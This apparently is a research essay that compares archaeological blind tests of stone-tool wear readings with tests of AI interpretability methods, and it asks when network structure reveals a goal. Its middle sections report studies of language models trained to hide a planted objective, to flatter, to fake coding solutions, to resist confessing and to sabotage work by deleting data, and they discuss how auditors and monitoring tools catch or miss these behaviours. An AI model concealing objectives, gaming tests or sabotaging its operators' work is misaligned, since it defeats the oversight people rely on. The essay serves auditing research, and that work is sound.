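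In one respect, names do less harm in networks than in archaeology. Each feature has a number and an exact definition in the autoencoder's weights, so two researchers can't disagree about which feature they are discussing, the way Hahn and Laplace did about endscrapers. The risk returns when people compare models, because they often match features by their descriptions. It also returns when people read only the names. Suppose an auditor searches the descriptions of a million features for "deception", finds a dozen matches, and reports that none was active while the model talked to customers. Those features may respond to stories about liars. If the model does mislead its customers, the features involved could have names like "polite reassurance" or "delivery dates", and the search would have missed them.

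## How often are functional readings right when the answer is known?

Researchers can measure how often feature names mislead an auditor only by testing the names on cases where the answer is known. Archaeologists who study wear on stone tools have run blind tests of this kind since the 1970s. One person makes the tools, uses each on a known material and cleans them. An analyst who hasn't been told how the tools were used then examines the edges under a microscope for polish, scratches and tiny chips, and reports which edge was used, which way it moved and what material it worked on.

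### Stone tools

In the late 1970s Mark Newcomer set one of the first tests for Lawrence Keeley, who had found that wood, bone, hide, meat and soft plants left recognisably different polishes on flint. The test greatly improved the method's reputation. In its description of Keeley's *Experimental Determination of Stone Tool Uses* (1980), the publisher advertises "remarkable agreement" between actual and inferred uses. A later study, *Prehistoric Tool Microwear Analysis*, cites the test among its evidence that such work has "reasonable accuracy and success".

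Evans (2014), in *On the importance of blind testing in archaeological science*, rescored Keeley's blind test by stricter rules. Keeley had identified the direction of use on 12 of 16 edges and the material on seven. Overall accuracy was 37.5%, or six edges. The two verdicts are compatible because Evans counted partly correct answers and guesses as wrong, and giving credit for them produces much higher agreement.

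Evans applied the same rules to the other published tests where the data allowed it. Across 642 readings, the analysts averaged 49.5% for the material, 68.7% for the direction of use and 42.7% overall. The score for material is well above guessing, since wood was the most common of about twenty materials and answering "wood" every time would have been right only about 19% of the time. But the accuracy is too low to rely on a single reading of a single tool, and Evans calls it unacceptable.

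Evans also warns against using these figures to attack working analysts. The strict marking was meant to expose the method's weak points, so it treats "unknown" as an error. An analyst studying a real site can decline to answer, or report only that the material was hard. In a 1990 test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, Douglas Bamforth named the right material for 17 of 29 edges, or 59%. Five of his other answers were "unknown", and without them the score is 17 out of 24, or 71%. The higher score is the better guide to how far to trust an answer Bamforth gave, and the lower score to how much of a collection the method could explain.

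Other features of the tests make the method look better than it is. Most tests used fresh tools, while archaeologists study tools that people and animals have trodden on and that have lain in the ground for thousands of years. John Shea and Joel Klenck tumbled some of their test tools to imitate trampling. Accuracy in identifying the material a tool was used on was 69% without tumbling and between 40% and 47% with it.

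Nearly 30% of the wrong answers about wood-working tools were "bone or antler", a confusion Keeley had already noted. The tools that analysts read correctly had been used for an average of 32 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for the rest. Analysts recognised an unused edge as unused in only 19 of 44 attempts, though some of the other answers may have been "unknown".

Rots, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Residues on Flaked Stone Artefacts*, gave three analysts 30 flints and asked them to infer uses from the residues. The analysts thought it was an ordinary accuracy test, but 16 of the flints had never been used. Some of those 16 had been mounted in a handle or had lain near someone working with resin or string. Residues from making, holding and mounting the tools significantly reduced the analysts' accuracy. Rots and colleagues recommend looking for wear first, and linking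 a residue to use only if it is dense along the edge.

Some results are more encouraging. Chan, Gibaja and colleagues, in *Towards an understanding of retouch flakes*, tested three analysts on 40 small flakes that came off tools during resharpening. The analysts were about as accurate as those in the older tests on whole tools, even though each flake preserves only a fragment of the original edge.

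### A flint specialist and five other rocks

Most use-wear research has been on flint. Taipale, Lepers and Rots, in *‘Blind’ perspectives on microwear formation on southern African lithic raw materials* (2026), tested how well that knowledge transfers to other rocks. Taipale, who had several years' experience with flint, analysed 22 tools without knowing how Lepers had used them. For comparison, Taipale had a large collection of flint tools with known uses and a small collection of quartz ones.

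| Rock | Analyst's experience with it | Overall score (out of 1) | Score for the worked material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicified mudstone | None, but it is similar to flint | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Hornfels | None, but it is fairly similar to flint | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Quartz | Less than a year | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Quartzite | Beginner | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Dolerite | None | 0.25 | 0.0 |

The overall score averages the scores on four questions: whether someone had used the tool, which edge they used, what motion they made and what they used it on. Partly correct answers earned half a point, so these figures are not comparable with Evans's.

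Taipale's experience with flint sometimes led to a definite wrong answer. Cutting reeds left less polish on the mudstone and hornfels than Taipale expected from flint, so both reed-cutting tools looked as if they had been used on wood. The hornfels also chipped easily, which made the reeds seem harder than they were. On one quartzite tool, Taipale correctly recognised wear from bone but took it for brief, accidental contact because it was patchy. The rock's rough surface had caused the patches. On two dolerite tools, Taipale saw the tiny chips from use only after learning which edge Lepers had used.

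Interpretability researchers similarly depend on GPT-2 and toy models, where they worked out many of the signatures they now look for elsewhere. The dolerite result suggests that relying on a signature in an unfamiliar architecture can lead to both missed functions and false identifications, since Taipale missed the real wear on one tool and mistook rounding on another edge for wear from use. But all 22 tools had been used, so the test couldn't measure how often a flint specialist would attribute a use to an unused flake.

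### Networks built from known programs

In interpretability, the closest equivalent to a replica tool is a network built to run a known program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at any familiar shape.

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used the Tracr compiler to turn many programs into transformer weights, then trained another network to recover each program from its weights alone. This network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its answers computed the same function as the original program.

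Which figure matters depends on the claim. An equivalent program predicts outputs as well as the original, but it may not show how the network works, because two programs can reach the same answers by different steps, like the two formulas for XOR. Some of the inexact answers may differ from the original only trivially, for instance in the order of two independent steps. The decompiler also had an easy version of the task, because it had learned from networks made by the same compiler as the ones it was tested on.

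Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024), by Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, aims to narrow this gap by training networks to contain a chosen circuit. During training, the researchers swap activity between inputs and penalise the network if its output doesn't change as the circuit predicts, or if parts outside the circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the researchers still know which parts belong to the circuit. They can therefore check an automatic circuit search against the right answer, which is impossible in GPT-2.

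### Benchmarks without an answer key

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares methods on four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the connections that matter for a task. The other tests how well they find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of a name. Methods have full access to the model's weights and activations.

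On the first track, the best methods either estimated each connection's importance from gradients or learned which connections to keep. On the second track, the best method was supervised and learned where a variable is from examples of how the output should change. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This is a poor result for a tool meant to find more meaningful units than neurons, but it covers only the variables that the benchmark tests.

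Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so the first track scores circuits of different sizes by how faithfully they reproduce the model's behaviour. A high-scoring circuit may still not be the one the model normally relies on, as with the nearly separate circuits Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Entrants improved on the earlier circuit scores by combining several methods and discarding parts whose contribution was unstable. The large gains on the second track came from methods with non-linear maps. It is unclear how much progress these gains represent, because Sutter and colleagues had used sufficiently flexible maps to match an algorithm to random networks. Running the winning methods on randomised copies of the models would help clarify this.

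### Looking for a planted objective

Auditing exercises test a broader kind of reading, in which investigators have to work out what is wrong with a whole model. In the best known, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained the model to exploit the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

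Four teams who knew none of this looked for the problem. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that reading a model's internals works, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents describing the flaws.

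Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. After training to resist questioning, the model almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. But a sparse autoencoder had a feature that became active when the model recommended a film, encouraged someone to vote or wrote a number with needless decimal places, each of which exploited a different flaw.

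In the original Llama, that feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an ordinary label would probably have made an auditor ignore it. The researchers recognised its importance because they knew what they had planted. They didn't run an auditing exercise, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know what was planted.

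Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent, which can start afresh each time, as the investigator. The team planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. They made 56 models by planting each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and combining each of these with a weaker or a stronger method of training the model not to confess.

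The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts for every combination of model and tool.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
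| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't look inside the model. Their success depended on a second language model that wrote the prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

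Tools that use the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents and then trained by the weaker method not to confess. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained by the stronger method not to confess. Altering activations to make the models more honest did harm partly because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

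Sometimes the tool found the evidence and the agent misread it. In the model that faked coding solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which are close to the planted behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another model, sceptical of AI regulation, features about governance led the agent to the answer in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with two of the tools that only prompt the model.

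These rates would probably be higher with a better investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study came out. But allowing ten guesses made success easier. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without that training. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

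Coin tosses would classify all five models correctly only once in 32 attempts, so the result probably wasn't luck. But two innocent models are too few to measure the rate of false alarms. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the worst conversations went unnoticed among thousands of others. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they did. All the evidence came from their behaviour, so the exercise doesn't test whether they could be recognised from their internals.

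### Labels and translations

Few tests of automated labels can compare them with a known correct answer, because nobody knows what most features respond to until someone has labelled them. For *FIND* (2023), Sarah Schwettmann, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues solved this problem by writing functions that imitate parts of a network. Language-model agents chose inputs, saw the outputs and then described each function. The best agents failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They often got the general behaviour right but missed an exception for a small range of inputs. This kind of error is worrying in a safety audit because a dangerous behaviour may be such an exception.

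Researchers can still check a real neuron's label against new text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts its label covered, and only on those. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether the model used them for the labelled concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

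Some newer tools work without a dictionary of features. One of them, the *activation oracle*, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In tests by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, it was one of the two best tools that use a model's internals. It beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours and found the scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 attempts.

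It is hard to tell where the oracle's fluent answers come from. Suppose it receives activations from a sentence about Paris and replies that the model is thinking about France. It may have read this from the activations, or it may have recognised only "Paris" and inferred France from its own knowledge. Millicent Li and colleagues examined several earlier tools of this type in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) and found that a language model could do well on the usual tests without seeing the activations, and that the descriptions often reflected what the describing model already knew. A fair test needs a fact that is in the activations but can't be guessed from the text, which is one reason planted secrets are useful.

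### Are planted mechanisms like learned ones?

Most of these tests use something that a person deliberately put in the network, and it may be unlike what training produces on its own. Thurnherr and Riesen attribute their decompiler's success partly to the simple form of compiled weights, and *Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces.

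Archaeologists have the same worry about replica tools. Most of the people who test them are archaeologists who learned to scrape hides as adults. Someone who grew up doing it may hold the tool at a different angle or discard it sooner, and so leave different wear.

Planted cases mostly work as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find a simple mechanism is unlikely to find a complicated one. But a method can also fail because the mechanism was planted. The sparse autoencoders in *AuditBench* were trained on the original Llama, so they may have had no feature for a behaviour that the researchers added later. An autoencoder might do better on a behaviour that the model already had when the autoencoder was trained.

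Another reply is that the tests are for comparing methods, and a ranking may carry over to real models even if the success rates don't. *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt this. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tools had lost almost all their advantage, although the planted behaviours were the same. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on models made in many different ways, because nobody knows which way best imitates future models.

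Researchers could also test functional readings without planting anything. Before anyone has tested a new model's behaviour thoroughly, a team could study its internals, write down what it expects particular features to do, and seal the predictions until others have run the tests. This would be slow, and it works only for functions that researchers can later establish by other means. The sample should include features that probably do nothing, because stone-tool analysts failed to recognise more than half of the unused edges they were given as unused.

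## When does structure show that a model has a goal?

A sealed prediction about one feature is fairly easy to check, because the feature either responds as predicted or doesn't. It is harder to check a claim that a whole model has a goal, partly because people use the word for four different findings:

1. *Representation.* The network's activations carry information about an outcome, such as where the exit of a maze is. A probe can show this if it does much better than a probe on the raw input or on a random network.
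2. *Route computation.* The network works out steps that lead to the outcome. Researchers have to find the steps and show that they depend on one another, so that blocking a later step changes an earlier one.
3. *Control.* Those steps determine what the network does. If researchers edit the route, the behaviour should follow the edited route.
4. *Pursuit.* The system keeps steering towards the outcome when circumstances change. This takes tests of the whole system, including some that separate the outcome from whatever usually accompanies it.

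Of these findings, only pursuit amounts to having a goal. Pursuit can occur without the others, and they can occur without it. For example, a thermostat pursues a set temperature without computing a route to it. A satnav computes a route to a destination but doesn't pursue it, since the driver can ignore the route.

A part can have a function even in a system that has no goal. A clock's pendulum is there to keep the hands moving at a steady rate, but if someone pushes the hands forward an hour, nothing in the clock corrects them. Similarly, training may have kept a curve detector because it helps to classify photographs, but the classifier just gives one answer per photograph and doesn't steer towards any outcome.

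### Cheese in a maze

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so going to the corner earned nearly the same reward as going to the cheese. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner.

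In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for activations in this network that track the cheese's position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked where the cheese was.

The researchers then replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity from a different maze. They measured whether this changed the network's most likely move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze.

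This is good evidence that the network represents the cheese and that the representation partly controls the mouse. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any edit did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that they had not found all the parts of the network that track the cheese.

The experiments don't show whether the network computes a route or simply marks a target and tends to move toward it. The study doesn't examine how the network deals with walls. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict whether the mouse would go for it, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps on the actual path. This fits the simpler explanation, because a network that chose by comparing routes would have little reason to be affected by straight-line distance.

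Three distances together predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues infer that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. But the same choices could come from a single rule that weighs how near the cheese is against a general tendency to go to the top right, and the channel edits don't distinguish between these explanations.

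### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence of route computation is much better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. It still behaved as if it planned. For instance, it solved more levels when it had time to compute before its first move. But it might instead have learned a large collection of heuristics that look like planning.

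In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box would next leave it and the side from which the agent would next enter it. The probes predicted these far better from the network's activations than from the raw board, and the predicted directions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

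These paths grew from both ends. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one that would. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour better and better.

To test whether the activations controlled the agent's route, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They edited the activations to mark the short route as one the agent would never take, and to point the agent or the box towards the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits based on random probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

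In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such a plan predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training rewards this pacing.

A later study read much of the algorithm from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found channels that each stand for one direction, so that high activity at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. The weights between channels build a plan as follows:

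1. Boxes, targets and the agent each start a short piece of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by about a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers wiped the stored activity of these 59 path channels at each step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. When they made the path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Together with the edited plans, this result makes it very hard to defend the view that the network is a collection of heuristics for particular positions.

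There is therefore strong evidence for the first three findings in Sokoban, but the fourth is less clear. Bush and colleagues saw the network adapt its plans when walls appeared or disappeared and when there were extra boxes, which is some evidence of pursuit. But it also formed plans on boards that had no agent to carry them out. And while moving the cheese in the maze separated the cheese from what accompanied it in training, these experiments don't do the same for getting boxes onto targets.

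Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a *mesa-optimiser*. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) for a trained system that itself searches for ways to satisfy some objective, which may differ from the one it was trained on. In the Sokoban agent, the two objectives differ slightly. Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step, but the path channels don't record path length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects first and then suppresses other paths. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

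### Finding checkmate and playing something else

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, when it suggests a move after a single pass. They asked whether the network considers future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board.

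The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. They then changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's top move changed but the weaker version's was hardly affected. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch activations from the changed position into one square at a time.

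The square where Leela's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than almost any other. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 ordinary squares reduced them by 0.55 on average. One attention head often carried information from the future square back to the square of the immediate move. A probe identified the future square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a random copy of the network.

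It isn't obvious why a network that only recognised patterns in the current position would use the landing square of a later move in this way. Heuristics alone are therefore an unlikely explanation, at least on these puzzles. But the puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, chosen because they probably required look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that Leela uses information up to seven moves ahead and reported evidence that it considers several lines.

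Signs of look-ahead in Leela don't show that look-ahead decides its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would play if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Almost half of these end in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described were all present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

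In most of these puzzles the right move was a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quieter move. Its late layers favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to counter this, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same change let Leela solve 519 more but made it fail 129 it had previously solved. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the sacrifice puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move, so training had not favoured the safe move in these positions.

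Someone who watched only Leela's moves would conclude that it had missed the checkmate, while someone who studied only the look-ahead circuit would expect it to play the checkmate. The full engine does find the right move in these puzzles when given enough search. Whether Leela reliably pursues a win therefore depends on whether "Leela" means the network or the engine.

### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

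A language model could end a line with a rhyme by choosing the last word when it gets there, or by choosing that word first and writing the line to suit it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested which method Claude 3.5 Haiku used. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

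The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed both and added a feature for "green", the final word changed, but only if they made the edit at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the line to words that led up to "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time, usually in a line that made sense.

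These results are hard to explain as improvisation. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan.

Several groups have since looked for planning in open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that reading a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict the later outputs of a model that just prints 0, 2, 4, 6, even though this involves no planning. They require an internal representation that both causes the later word (*forward planning*) and shapes the words before it so that they lead there (*backward planning*).

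In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, a feature for "accountant" helped make the model write "an" rather than "a" before that word, which is backward planning over a very short distance. In couplets, editing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the lines the model wrote after the edit set up the new rhyme no better than its original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model identifies the rhyme in advance but hardly writes towards it.

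In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether a model's information about a coming rhyme controls the rhyme it writes. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did. Those two kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so the information the probe found at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme they wrote.

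*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four smaller models. Adding a word's feature there made that word the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from another poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original result holds, not a refutation, because the models are far smaller than Haiku and the method of finding features differed.

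*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. The paper treats a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line as forward planning, but a model that looks back at "grab it" when producing a rhyme might have that representation too. Backward planning distinguishes these two explanations, and the evidence for it is strongest in Haiku. Planning mostly increased with model size in these studies, so a negative result in a small model is weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

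These experiments mostly change the target. To test for pursuit, researchers could keep the target fixed and disrupt the line leading to it, for example by replacing the first few words after the model has selected "rabbit". If the model then changed the rest of the line so that it still ended on "rabbit", it would be pursuing that word, but if the line ended on "habit", it would be pursuing a rhyme.

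### Is a goal a part or a pattern?

Many of these researchers treat a goal as something to find inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches for options that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Mini and colleagues described their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API". If goals are like this, researchers might be able to find a dangerous one before the model acts on it.

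The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has the goal and acts sensibly to reach it. He called this way of predicting behavior the *intentional stance*. In *Brainstorms* (1978) he recalls a programmer who said a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the program played, but nothing in the program stated such a rule, and the tendency came from many parts working together.

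The Sokoban agent's preference for short paths is a modern example. An observer who assumed that the agent tries to save steps would nearly always predict its behavior correctly, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of path length in its plans. Anyone who searched only for a stored objective would wrongly conclude that the agent had no such preference.

Ned Block objected to purely behavioural accounts in 1981 by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would behave intelligently without thinking at all. The usual reply is that such a table could never fit in the universe. A more practical problem is that different goals can predict the same behaviour in every situation tested. In the training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" were almost impossible to tell apart.

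*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds problems with both approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion seems too strong, because once researchers have chosen a candidate goal and a set of situations, two laboratories should get the same answer about how well the goal predicts the behaviour. However, researchers can't get the list of candidate goals from the data.

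Dennett's view is the better account of what a goal is, because pursuing a goal is a matter of what a system does across many situations. Looking inside the system is still useful, since nobody can test every situation and knowing the mechanism is often the best guide to what will happen in the untested ones.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Roughly, they ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. Take an agent with four possible moves at each step, one of which is best for the proposed goal. If it makes that move 70% of the time and chooses evenly among the others, the average gain is

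$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.25} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.64 \text{ bits}$$

per move. An agent that always made the best move would score 2 bits, and one that moved at random would score 0.

The score doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues a goal badly from one that doesn't care about the goal, since both often make the wrong move. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how well language models did on a task with how well they should have done given their measured abilities.

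Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, added evidence from inside the model. In their behavioural tests, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through small grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on incidental details of a particular layout. When it needed a key to open a door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

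The researchers also decoded a rough map from the model's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Decoding the map could help in judging whether an agent that makes mistakes has a goal. An agent that heads for the wrong square may have the goal in the wrong place on its map, so its behaviour alone would make it look less goal-directed than it is.

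Behaviour can also be evidence of structure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that an agent able to meet a wide enough range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the goals require more planning. This is a reason to expect capable agents to contain world models, but it isn't evidence about what they pursue, because the same world model would be useful for almost any goal.

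Structure is probably most useful for suggesting which goals to test. Suppose a shopping assistant always recommends products that its users like, and in every test those products are also the most profitable for the shop. Its behaviour fits both the goal of pleasing users and the goal of maximising profit. If researchers find that a feature for profit margins strongly affects its recommendations, they can then test whether it recommends a product that users would like but the shop would lose money on.
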